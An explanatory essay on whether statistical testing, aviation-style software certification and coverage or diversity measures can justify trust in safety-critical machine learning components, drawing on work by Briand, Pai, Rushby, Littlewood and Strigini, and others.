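# Whether testing can justify trust in safety-critical machine learning

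## What it means for an imperfect model to be good enough

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use it for tasks whose rules are hard to write down, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image or signs of disease in an eye scan. Some of these tasks are safety-critical, meaning an error can injure or kill someone. The part of a system that is trained on data is its learned component, which usually works alongside conventional software, sensors and human operators.

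Before a safety-critical machine learning system goes into use, a manufacturer, a regulator or a hospital has to decide whether it can be trusted. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing, Lionel Briand (2022) described testing as still the main way to gain that trust. He listed this question among the difficulties: "Models are never perfect, but how do we decide whether they are good enough?" Since every model makes some errors, whoever approves one has to say which errors are tolerable, and how many.

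### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes ordinary software as constructed deductively, meaning that programmers write down the rules that govern its behaviour. A tester can then compare the program with its specification and work through the code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has testers exercise the conditions that contribute to each decision in the code. A neural network's code contains few such decisions. The network's behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights that a training algorithm has set, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well.

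The training data in effect replaces a written specification, and it is always incomplete. Nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan of the same scene. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of US experts traces the resulting errors to several sources. The data may have gaps. Learning methods tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Human annotators mislabel some examples. A model may also rely on a coincidence in the data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Better data reduces these problems, but a distant figure in fog will still be ambiguous, and the committee concludes that learned perception will never be perfect.

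The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. Briand described an automated emergency brake whose test scenarios vary in light, weather, road shape, the car's speed, the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and the presence of parked cars and trees. Ten such variables with ten settings each would give ten billion scenarios. Mathematical proof could in principle cover them all, but developers still have to rely on testing because, according to the National Academies, the available proof methods handle only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks.

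### Mispredictions and system failures

Suppose an emergency braking system photographs the road many times a second. In one frame, a parked van partly hides a pedestrian, and the learned component reports an empty road. In the next frame, it detects her, and the car brakes in time. The component made a misprediction, which is a wrong output, whether or not harm follows. The system did not fail, because a system failure is a breach of a safety requirement by the whole system after all its safeguards have acted. Briand made the same distinction, since system failures depend both on mispredictions and on how well the countermeasures work.

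Designers can deliberately build a system to compensate for some of its model's errors. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that people do not vanish from the road, so a system that has already detected someone can ignore a few frames in which it fails to detect them. They also note that some errors are more serious than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph, although an accuracy score counts each as one error.

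Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out how far a network's error rate per image can differ from the system's error rate per operation. His example is an aircraft braking system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs during taxiing and warn the crew. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. If each image were an independent trial, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images would cause the system to miss it about once in 20,000 operations, which is well within the target.

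The calculation depends heavily on mispredictions being independent, which they are not, because successive images of one sign share the same light and the same dirt on the lens. Pai acknowledges this and argues that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but must verify the finished component on real sequences of images. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all twelve, a 10% misprediction rate becomes a 10% rate of system failure, which is 500 times the limit.

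### What a measured error rate refers to

An error rate means little without the conditions to which it applies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, for example motorways in daylight and good weather. The operational profile adds how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Pai's definition of a model's error probability shows why the profile matters:

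P(misprediction) = Σ Pr(x) · e(x)

Here Pr(x) is how often input x occurs, e(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and the sum runs over all inputs. The same model therefore has different error rates in different places. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. It misses 1.9% of pedestrians overall in a fleet of cars that meets a tenth of them at night, and 5.5% in a fleet that meets half of them at night. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the profile can differ from both the training data and the test data, and that it can change after deployment. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift.

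To count errors, a tester needs a test oracle, meaning whatever supplies the correct answer for each test. For images, this is often a person who labels them, which is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the correct labels by adjudicating their disagreements instead of by majority vote. A simulator can also serve as an oracle, since it holds the true position of every object in the scene, but only if it resembles reality closely enough.

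The failure rate is the probability of a system failure per hour, mile or decision. Testers can only estimate it from a limited number of trials, so they attach a confidence level to the estimate. The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if they repeated the whole test many times, not the probability that the system is safe. High confidence takes a lot of data, even for modest claims. In Pai's example, a developer who wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than 1.2 percentage points needs at least 26,393 independent images. That figure comes from a cautious formula that assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, and other methods may need fewer.

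### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is the stated condition that a system must meet before anyone may use it. Four kinds recur across industries.

- Under a fixed failure rate, the developer must show that the system fails no more often than a stated limit per hour, mile or decision. This takes a statistical estimate from trials that match the operational profile, and a stricter limit takes more trials.
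- Under a comparison, the developer must show that the system does at least as well as the people or equipment now doing the job. This takes measurements of both on the same cases or in similar conditions.
- Under the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle of UK regulation, those responsible must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. This takes an account of the remaining options, what each would cost and how much risk it would remove.
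- Under a prescribed process, the developer must follow set steps of design, review and testing, which become stricter as the possible harm grows. The evidence is the record of that work, and it need not include a measured failure rate.

Civil aviation combines fixed limits on failure rates with a prescribed development process. A fault with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers verify such limits for hardware, but the guidance for software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on rigorous development. Learned components fit this division badly because they are software with a measurable error rate. Pai expects regulators to ask for both kinds of evidence.

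Comparing a model with human experts is complicated because the experts differ from one another. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for referring patients with retinal disease, which its developers compared with eight specialists. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. That difference doesn't show whether the model did better than the other specialists, or whether it made more errors of another kind. According to the guidance, there may be no single comparator in such cases.

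*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies ALARP to industrial weld inspection. The researchers trained a neural network to find defects in X-ray images of welds and tested it on 246 images. It passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound. They then compared the expected cost, including the cost of later weld failures, of three arrangements: a human inspector for every image, at £350 each; the network alone; and a hybrid in which the inspector examines only the welds that the network flags for the more serious defects. If all the defects were cracks, the hybrid had the lowest expected cost only where more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. If they were all porosity, the threshold was 82.4%. The same network could therefore be good enough for one construction project but not for another.

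Their treatment of uncertainty is also useful. The network made no errors on the 60 welds with the most serious defect, incomplete penetration. Their statistical model, which starts by treating all four possible answers as equally likely, still implies an almost 5% chance that the network would misclassify the next such weld. However, choosing the option with the lowest expected cost only approximates ALARP, which can require a company to pay for a safer, more expensive option as long as the extra cost is not disproportionate.

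### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

Testers can have two different aims. In debug testing, they try to expose as many errors as possible, regardless of how often those errors would occur in use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) credits this term to Frankl and colleagues. In operational testing, they draw test cases according to the operational profile, so that the results can support an estimate of reliability. Most research on testing deep learning has pursued the first aim, according to *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (2021).

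Finding a model's faults and estimating its performance call for different tests. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) formally defines both aims for a tester who can label only a fixed number of inputs. A tester looking for faults wants the subset on which the model scores worst, while a tester estimating performance wants the subset on which the model's score is closest to its score on the full set. The number of errors in a fault-finding test is a poor count of the underlying faults, because one cause can produce many mispredictions.

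Briand's group tested a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face, which a car could use to detect drowsiness. With a simulator and a search algorithm, the researchers generated images that made the network badly misplace more than 93% of these points on average. This method worked well for finding weaknesses, and it led them to causes such as shadows and too few training examples of hidden points. But the network would not necessarily misplace 93% of the points on real drivers, because the search selected difficult images. A misplaced point also does not always cause a system failure, since the car can sometimes use other points for the same purpose.

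If testers choose inputs because they look troublesome and the model handles all of them, the testers have learned that those inputs are not a problem. They don't know what share of real situations the inputs represent, so they cannot turn the result into a failure rate. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) likewise argue in *Operation is the hardest teacher* that test coverage and error counts both give only an indirect and inaccurate measure of accuracy in operation.

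Random sampling from operational data gives an estimate of a network's error rate, but it is an inefficient way to find faults. If a network mispredicts 1% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 mispredictions and give an estimate of about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Someone has to label all 1,000 inputs to find those 10 mispredictions.

The same tests can, to some extent, both find errors and estimate accuracy. DeepEST, a method developed by Guerriero and colleagues, favours inputs likely to cause errors, such as those that are unlike the training data or on which the network reports low confidence, and then corrects its accuracy estimate for this preference. In the simplest version of such a correction, if night images are ten times as likely to be selected as day images, each error on a night image counts a tenth as much in the estimate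 as an error on a day image. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many mispredictions as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight sampling techniques and found that its new ones did better than the older ones, including DeepEST, in almost all settings.

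The correction works only if the tester knows each input's chance of selection and the pool of inputs resembles real use. If conditions change after the test, the true accuracy may be well below the estimate. All these sampling methods also estimate how often a model errs on stored data, not how often the whole system fails. Briand warned that such offline tests leave out the vehicle's physical movement and how errors build up over time. To estimate a system's failure rate, testers have to run the whole system, on the road or in a sufficiently realistic simulator, and count breaches of its safety requirements.

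## Flight-control software and one failure in a billion hours

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, and software decides how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A serious software fault could crash the aircraft, so engineers had to ask how far testing could justify trust in the software long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. Their programs were written by hand, which made the problem easier than it is for a learned component, but they still could not solve it by testing alone.

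### Where the target comes from

US and European rules classify failure conditions in airliners by severity. The most severe, called catastrophic, would prevent continued safe flight and landing. These must be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limits for the next two classes are about one in 10 million and one in 100,000.

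Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the billion-hour figure in two ways. The first starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours, and assumes that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each. For none of these 100 conditions to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour. The second starts from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 failure conditions also gives one in a billion per hour.

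Both derivations depend on a count of about 100 such conditions, which the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) calls an arbitrary assumption. The fleet in the first derivation is also small by modern standards, since manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying the same hours as in that derivation, would accumulate about 100 million hours. Any one failure condition exactly at its limit would then have about a 10% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. If all 100 conditions were exactly at their limits, we would expect about ten catastrophic failures over that period.

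The target therefore applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and the guidance offers it as an aid to engineering judgement. Engineers also did not have to show that software met it. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the requirement for civil airliners excluded software faults. They object that if the limit comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

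### How many failure-free hours the target would take

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

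(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation for the zero-failure bound works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 failure-free trials and the approximation gives 3,000.

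When the limit is one failure in a billion hours, each hour of operation counts as a trial, so the tester needs about three billion failure-free hours. That would take one machine running day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years.

Even these figures assume that the test hours follow the operational profile, that the test oracle catches every failure and that nobody changes the software during the test. A failure during the test increases the required number of hours. A system that just meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test, and it must be about 28 times better than the limit to have a 90% chance.

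### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that nobody could demonstrate such failure rates for complex software before putting it into service. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. Their main example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the hourly target. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

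They then examined several ways to shorten the test, including running it faster than real time. This helps if the system normally receives few inputs. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the test would take a little over a year. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and usually keeps its computer busy, which leaves little room to speed up the test.

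Another approach is to extrapolate from the repair history. As programmers fix faults, failures become rarer, and a reliability growth model projects this trend forward. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

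The most promising shortcut was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so teams that never speak to each other still make mistakes on the same inputs.

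Testers cannot easily measure how often versions fail together, because joint failures are as rare as the system failures they are trying to rule out. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failures in 100 years of testing and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

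Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. This lets them ask directly how likely a program is to survive a further period, which a confidence level does not say. Suppose the observer starts out treating all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the revised belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives:

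P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

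Littlewood and Strigini accept that their starting belief is unrealistic, since no engineer is this ignorant about a program that a competent team has built. They therefore also consider an observer who starts with more confidence. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and has passed a 1,000-hour test. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the observer must have believed from the start that the chance was nearly even (46% in one of their examples). The test adds almost nothing, so the justification for the conclusion depends almost entirely on the reasons for the initial belief. Later work on conservative Bayesian inference tried to limit this dependence.

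Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, corrected readers who thought their earlier work had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. By then, faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more hours of operation. But once the number of hours is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the test oracle are reliable.

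One option is to require less reliability from the software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible to test. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection. This approach is easier to apply to a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only occasionally, than to flight controls, which must work throughout the flight.

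### Certifying how the software is made

Aviation regulators instead accepted evidence about how the software was made. DO-178B, published in 1992, set out the activities and documents that developers must produce. A draft gave the reason for leaving out failure probabilities: the methods for estimating them "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini were unimpressed. In their reading, aviation demanded a very low failure probability, admitted that nobody could prove it and then settled for some other, insufficient method. The successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 with modest changes to the core guidance and new supplements, including one on formal methods, according to the software vendor AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*

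Under DO-178B, engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. People independent of the development team must do some of the work.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Tracing these links exposes any requirement the programmers left out, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody intended.

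For level A software, testers must also meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Wherever a decision in the program depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and":

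| On the ground? | Levers at idle? | Correct rule ("and") | Faulty rule ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| No | Yes | Block | Allow |
| Yes | No | Block | Allow |
| No | No | Block | Block |

A tester who wanted only to see the program both allow and block reverse thrust could try "yes, yes" and "no, no", and the faulty program would pass. This pair does not satisfy MC/DC, because both conditions change at once. The tester needs to compare "yes, yes" with "no, yes" to show the effect of being on the ground, and with "yes, no" to show the effect of the levers. Either "no, yes" or "yes, no" would expose the mistake. With ten conditions joined by "and", MC/DC needs only 11 tests, while testing every combination needs 1,024.

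Rushby points out that MC/DC does more than make the tests thorough. Testers have to derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach the required coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. This process also exposes code that no requirement-based test can reach.

None of this produces a failure rate. Rushby calls it a conundrum that developers show a lower failure rate by doing more work on correctness. The permitted rate for catastrophic failures is 100 times lower than for the next class down, but level A adds only one objective to those of level B and requires more of the work to be independent.

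One answer, which Rushby traces to Strigini, Littlewood and a colleague, is that careful development is evidence that the software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, so:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software is imperfect, and imperfect software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, the probability of failure on a demand is at most one in 10 million. The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

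### What a clean record can show

The best argument for aviation's approach is its service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Software errors had, however, caused close calls. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres that its crew had not commanded, because a software error let a navigation unit accept data from a failed accelerometer. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the testers had not considered all possible input conditions.

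The record has looked less clean since 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor readings, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, so it is debatable whether this was a software error, but it was certainly a system failure. It also fits Rushby's earlier observation that most software errors come from incorrect requirements. Tracing and coverage can show that code matches its requirements, but they are much weaker at showing that the requirements are right.

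Even a record with no failures would not confirm the billion-hour target for a single type of aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft flew a total of 100 million hours without a given failure, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target rate. The regulator also has to decide whether to approve the aircraft before the fleet has flown those hours.

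Pooling the records of many aircraft types gives more flight hours, but it assumes that a new program resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a development method's next product is to meet its requirement, given the method's past success. If an observer starts with no view of the method, and all n of its earlier products met their requirement, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, there is a 1 in 22 chance that the next product will not meet its requirement. For requirements this strict, observers probably could not confirm the first 20 successes either.

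Rushby thinks DO-178B does seem to work, but he lists other likely causes of the good record. Aviation investigates its accidents thoroughly, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies do most of the work under close oversight. The record is good evidence that the standard and these conditions together produce safe software of a familiar kind. It is much weaker evidence that following the same objectives would make an unfamiliar kind of component safe.

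### Which steps lose their meaning for a trained network

Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that aviation's method for assuring software depends on what he calls actionable specifications, which describe what the software must do precisely enough for engineers to turn them into code and tests. A network trained to classify pictures of birds has no such specification, because nobody can write down what makes something a hummingbird, even if there are gigabytes of examples.

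Machine learning weakens traceability. Developers can link a requirement to the training data and to the network as a whole, but they cannot identify the weights that implement it, or any weights that implement behavior nobody required. They also can no longer derive tests from detailed requirements. Instead, they usually measure performance on examples held back from training, which at best supports a statistical argument.

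The coverage criterion is too easy for a neural network to meet, because the network's code contains few decisions and is the same whether the network has learned its task well or badly. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe considers that kind of coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

Machine learning most weakens the argument from possible perfection. A careful team might hope that a short, simple program contains no dangerous fault. But the developers of a network that interprets camera images already know that it mispredicts, so its probability of perfection is practically zero. Good development practice can still make the errors rarer, but someone then has to estimate how often they lead to a system failure. That estimate is again limited by the zero-failure bound, unless the rest of the system can catch most of the errors.

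Engineers can still use parts of the old method, such as reviewing the plans, controlling which version of the network goes into the aircraft and applying DO-178C to the conventional code around it. Goodloe recommends starting with tasks that do have actionable specifications, such as managing fuel, which conventional software already does. A runtime monitor can also enforce a precise rule on a component that has no precise specification. For example, it can check that an autopilot stays inside a permitted area, though not that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird.

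### Proving part of the problem and sampling the rest

Recent work reduces the testing needed by combining it with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that divides a program's possible inputs into regions according to the branches in its code. If an automated solver can prove that every input in a region gives a correct result, DiSE does not test that region. It samples only from the regions that the solver could not settle, then combines the proofs and test results into one bound on the failure rate.

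Their example is a small safety monitor that always gives the right answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the inputs it receives in use. One call to the solver verifies its answers for all of these. Random sampling from normal use would reach the remaining inputs only about once in 176 tries, so a test aimed at them is worth about 176 random ones.

This can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose the unproven region contains a fraction w of all inputs in use, and the program may fail on at most a fraction τ of inputs overall. Failures can then happen only inside the region, where the permitted rate is τ/w, so the zero-failure bound falls from 3/τ to 3w/τ. With τ at one in a billion and w at 1 in 1,000, three billion test runs become three million. If w is no larger than τ, the tester needs no runs.

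But these limits are per input, not per flight hour. Flight-control software that handles ten inputs a second processes 36,000 an hour, so to meet the hourly target it can fail on only about 3 inputs in 100 trillion. Proving the software correct on all but a thousandth of inputs would cut the test from three billion hours of operation to three million, which is still about 340 years for one machine running in real time.

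Ray and Thakkar calculated the billion-to-one case but did not test it. Their main experiment used 126 programs from a public collection, with at most 2,000 samples for each. DiSE determined the rate exactly for 59 programs, while a method that used proof without sampling did so for 51. DiSE's median margin of error was 0.003, which is useful for many purposes but several orders of magnitude larger than the aviation target.

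The method may also be hard to apply to a perception network. The operational profile must be known exactly, and the tool assumes that inputs vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a camera image are closely related. The tool handled only integer programs with simple arithmetic, but networks normally use floating-point numbers. Dividing the inputs by branches would also be difficult, because many networks consist of units that each switch between two simple rules, and 1,000 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

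Ray and Thakkar regard most of these restrictions as limits of the current tool that could be removed by replacing some of its components. The need for a precise definition of failure is harder to remove, because the solver requires an exact statement of what to prove. An engineer can specify when a terrain warning comes too late, but for a network that detects pedestrians, the engineer would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian.

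## Image classifiers and the search for an adequate test set

Developers usually judge an image classifier by the share of images held back from training that it classifies correctly. A high score on photographs of sunny streets is little evidence that the classifier will work in fog. A test set is adequate if it is large and varied enough for its purpose. Sahu and Carlan (2024) write in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for learned components.

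Researchers first tried to measure how varied the tests were by looking inside the network or at the images. More recent work treats the test set as a statistical sample of the conditions in which people will use the system.

### Counting the neurons that a test activates

A neural network passes an image through layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one output. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea of code coverage to these networks. They proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test image. In most of the networks they examined, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

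Their paper illustrates the idea with a network that tells cars from faces. In a simplified version with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5, two photographs might produce these outputs:

| Test image | "Wheel" neuron | "Headlight" neuron | "Nose" neuron | "Red" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Pale face | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The car activates three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75%. The face activates the fourth and brings coverage to 100%. Suppose the network mistakes clowns for cars because most of the red things in its training data were cars. Only an image that activates "nose" and "red" together would expose this, and neither photograph does. Pei and colleagues used a red nose as an example of something random testing would miss, but a test set with full neuron coverage can miss it too.

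The DeepXplore tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. It altered images to raise coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. One steering network correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy. However, the search aimed for both disagreement and coverage, so its success doesn't show that coverage alone is a good guide. The method also misses mistakes that all the networks share, which is the weakness that Knight and Leveson found in redundant programs.

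Later studies examined coverage separately. Li and colleagues (2019), cited by Briand, found only a weak correlation between coverage and misclassifications on natural images. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to raise coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural-looking images and a bias towards certain answers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title, where robustness means a network's resistance to small changes in its input.

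Coverage had looked better in earlier studies partly because of the images they used. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, point out that most of those studies relied on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network err. Coverage responded to these images, but they are mostly unrealistic, and several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and errors on natural images.

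### Measuring surprise and diversity

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compares each test image with the training images. It treats the outputs of the network's neurons for an image as the image's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. In one version, the tester measures the distance a from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network chose, then the distance b from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. The test image's surprise is a/b.

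An image with a = 2 and b = 8 has a surprise of 0.25 and closely resembles the training images. With a = 6 and b = 4, the surprise is 1.5, and the network is more likely to misclassify the image. To score a test set, the tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals and counts the intervals that contain at least one test image.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues, a group that includes Briand, wanted a measure that does not need access to the network, because outside suppliers often don't grant it. They used a separate, ready-made network to turn each image into a list of features, such as shapes and colours. If V is a table with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of a set S is:

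G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image has the features (0.9, 0.1), almost a copy of the first, the diversity falls to 0.01, and for two identical images it is zero. Testers therefore have to remove duplicates first. They also cannot score a set with more images than features.

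To check such measures against faults rather than mispredictions, the group sorted similar mispredictions into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. Briand's talk reported results for 60 subsets of 300 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The Spearman rank correlation with the number of faults was 0.33 for geometric diversity and 0.25 for surprise coverage, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the measure and the fault count put the subsets in the same order. If there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.33 about 1% of the time and one as strong as 0.25 about 7% of the time, so only the result for geometric diversity meets the usual 5% cut-off.

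With only 60 subsets, both figures are uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.54 for diversity and −0.01 to 0.47 for surprise. The intervals overlap too much for this experiment alone to show which measure is better, though Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded from four datasets and five networks that geometric diversity does far better than coverage. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the subsets' fault rankings. A tester may be able to use it to decide which images to label first, but not to decide when to stop labelling.

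### Newer criteria and the missing stopping point

The evidence for coverage has not improved much since then. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the results of studies comparing coverage with model quality as generally discouraging.

Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example why testers cannot use the criterion to decide when to stop. Suppose two test images produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, which gives a variance of 100. If the tester adds two images with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the first two images.

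To remedy this, the inventors ignored any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the tester runs the ±10 images first and 62.5 if the ±5 images come first. In experiments, the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how much is left to cover. Two of the critics had helped to invent surprise adequacy, so they are not opposed to coverage measures in general, and they still see a use for this one in guiding tools that generate tests.

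Kim and colleagues also object to treating coverage and fault-finding as the same thing. A test set of only odd cases may expose many faults but leave ordinary situations untested.

Sahu and Carlan deliberately look for hard cases. They treat a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new tests are good, and performance did drop in their two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. They would call a test set adequate once it uncovers defects of every type that engineers have identified as safety-critical. This gives testers a stopping point, but that point depends on which defect types the engineers have listed.

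### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as possible. They gathered new photographs from the same website and paid workers to check which ones showed the stated object. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The team also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and scores there fell by 3 to 15 points.

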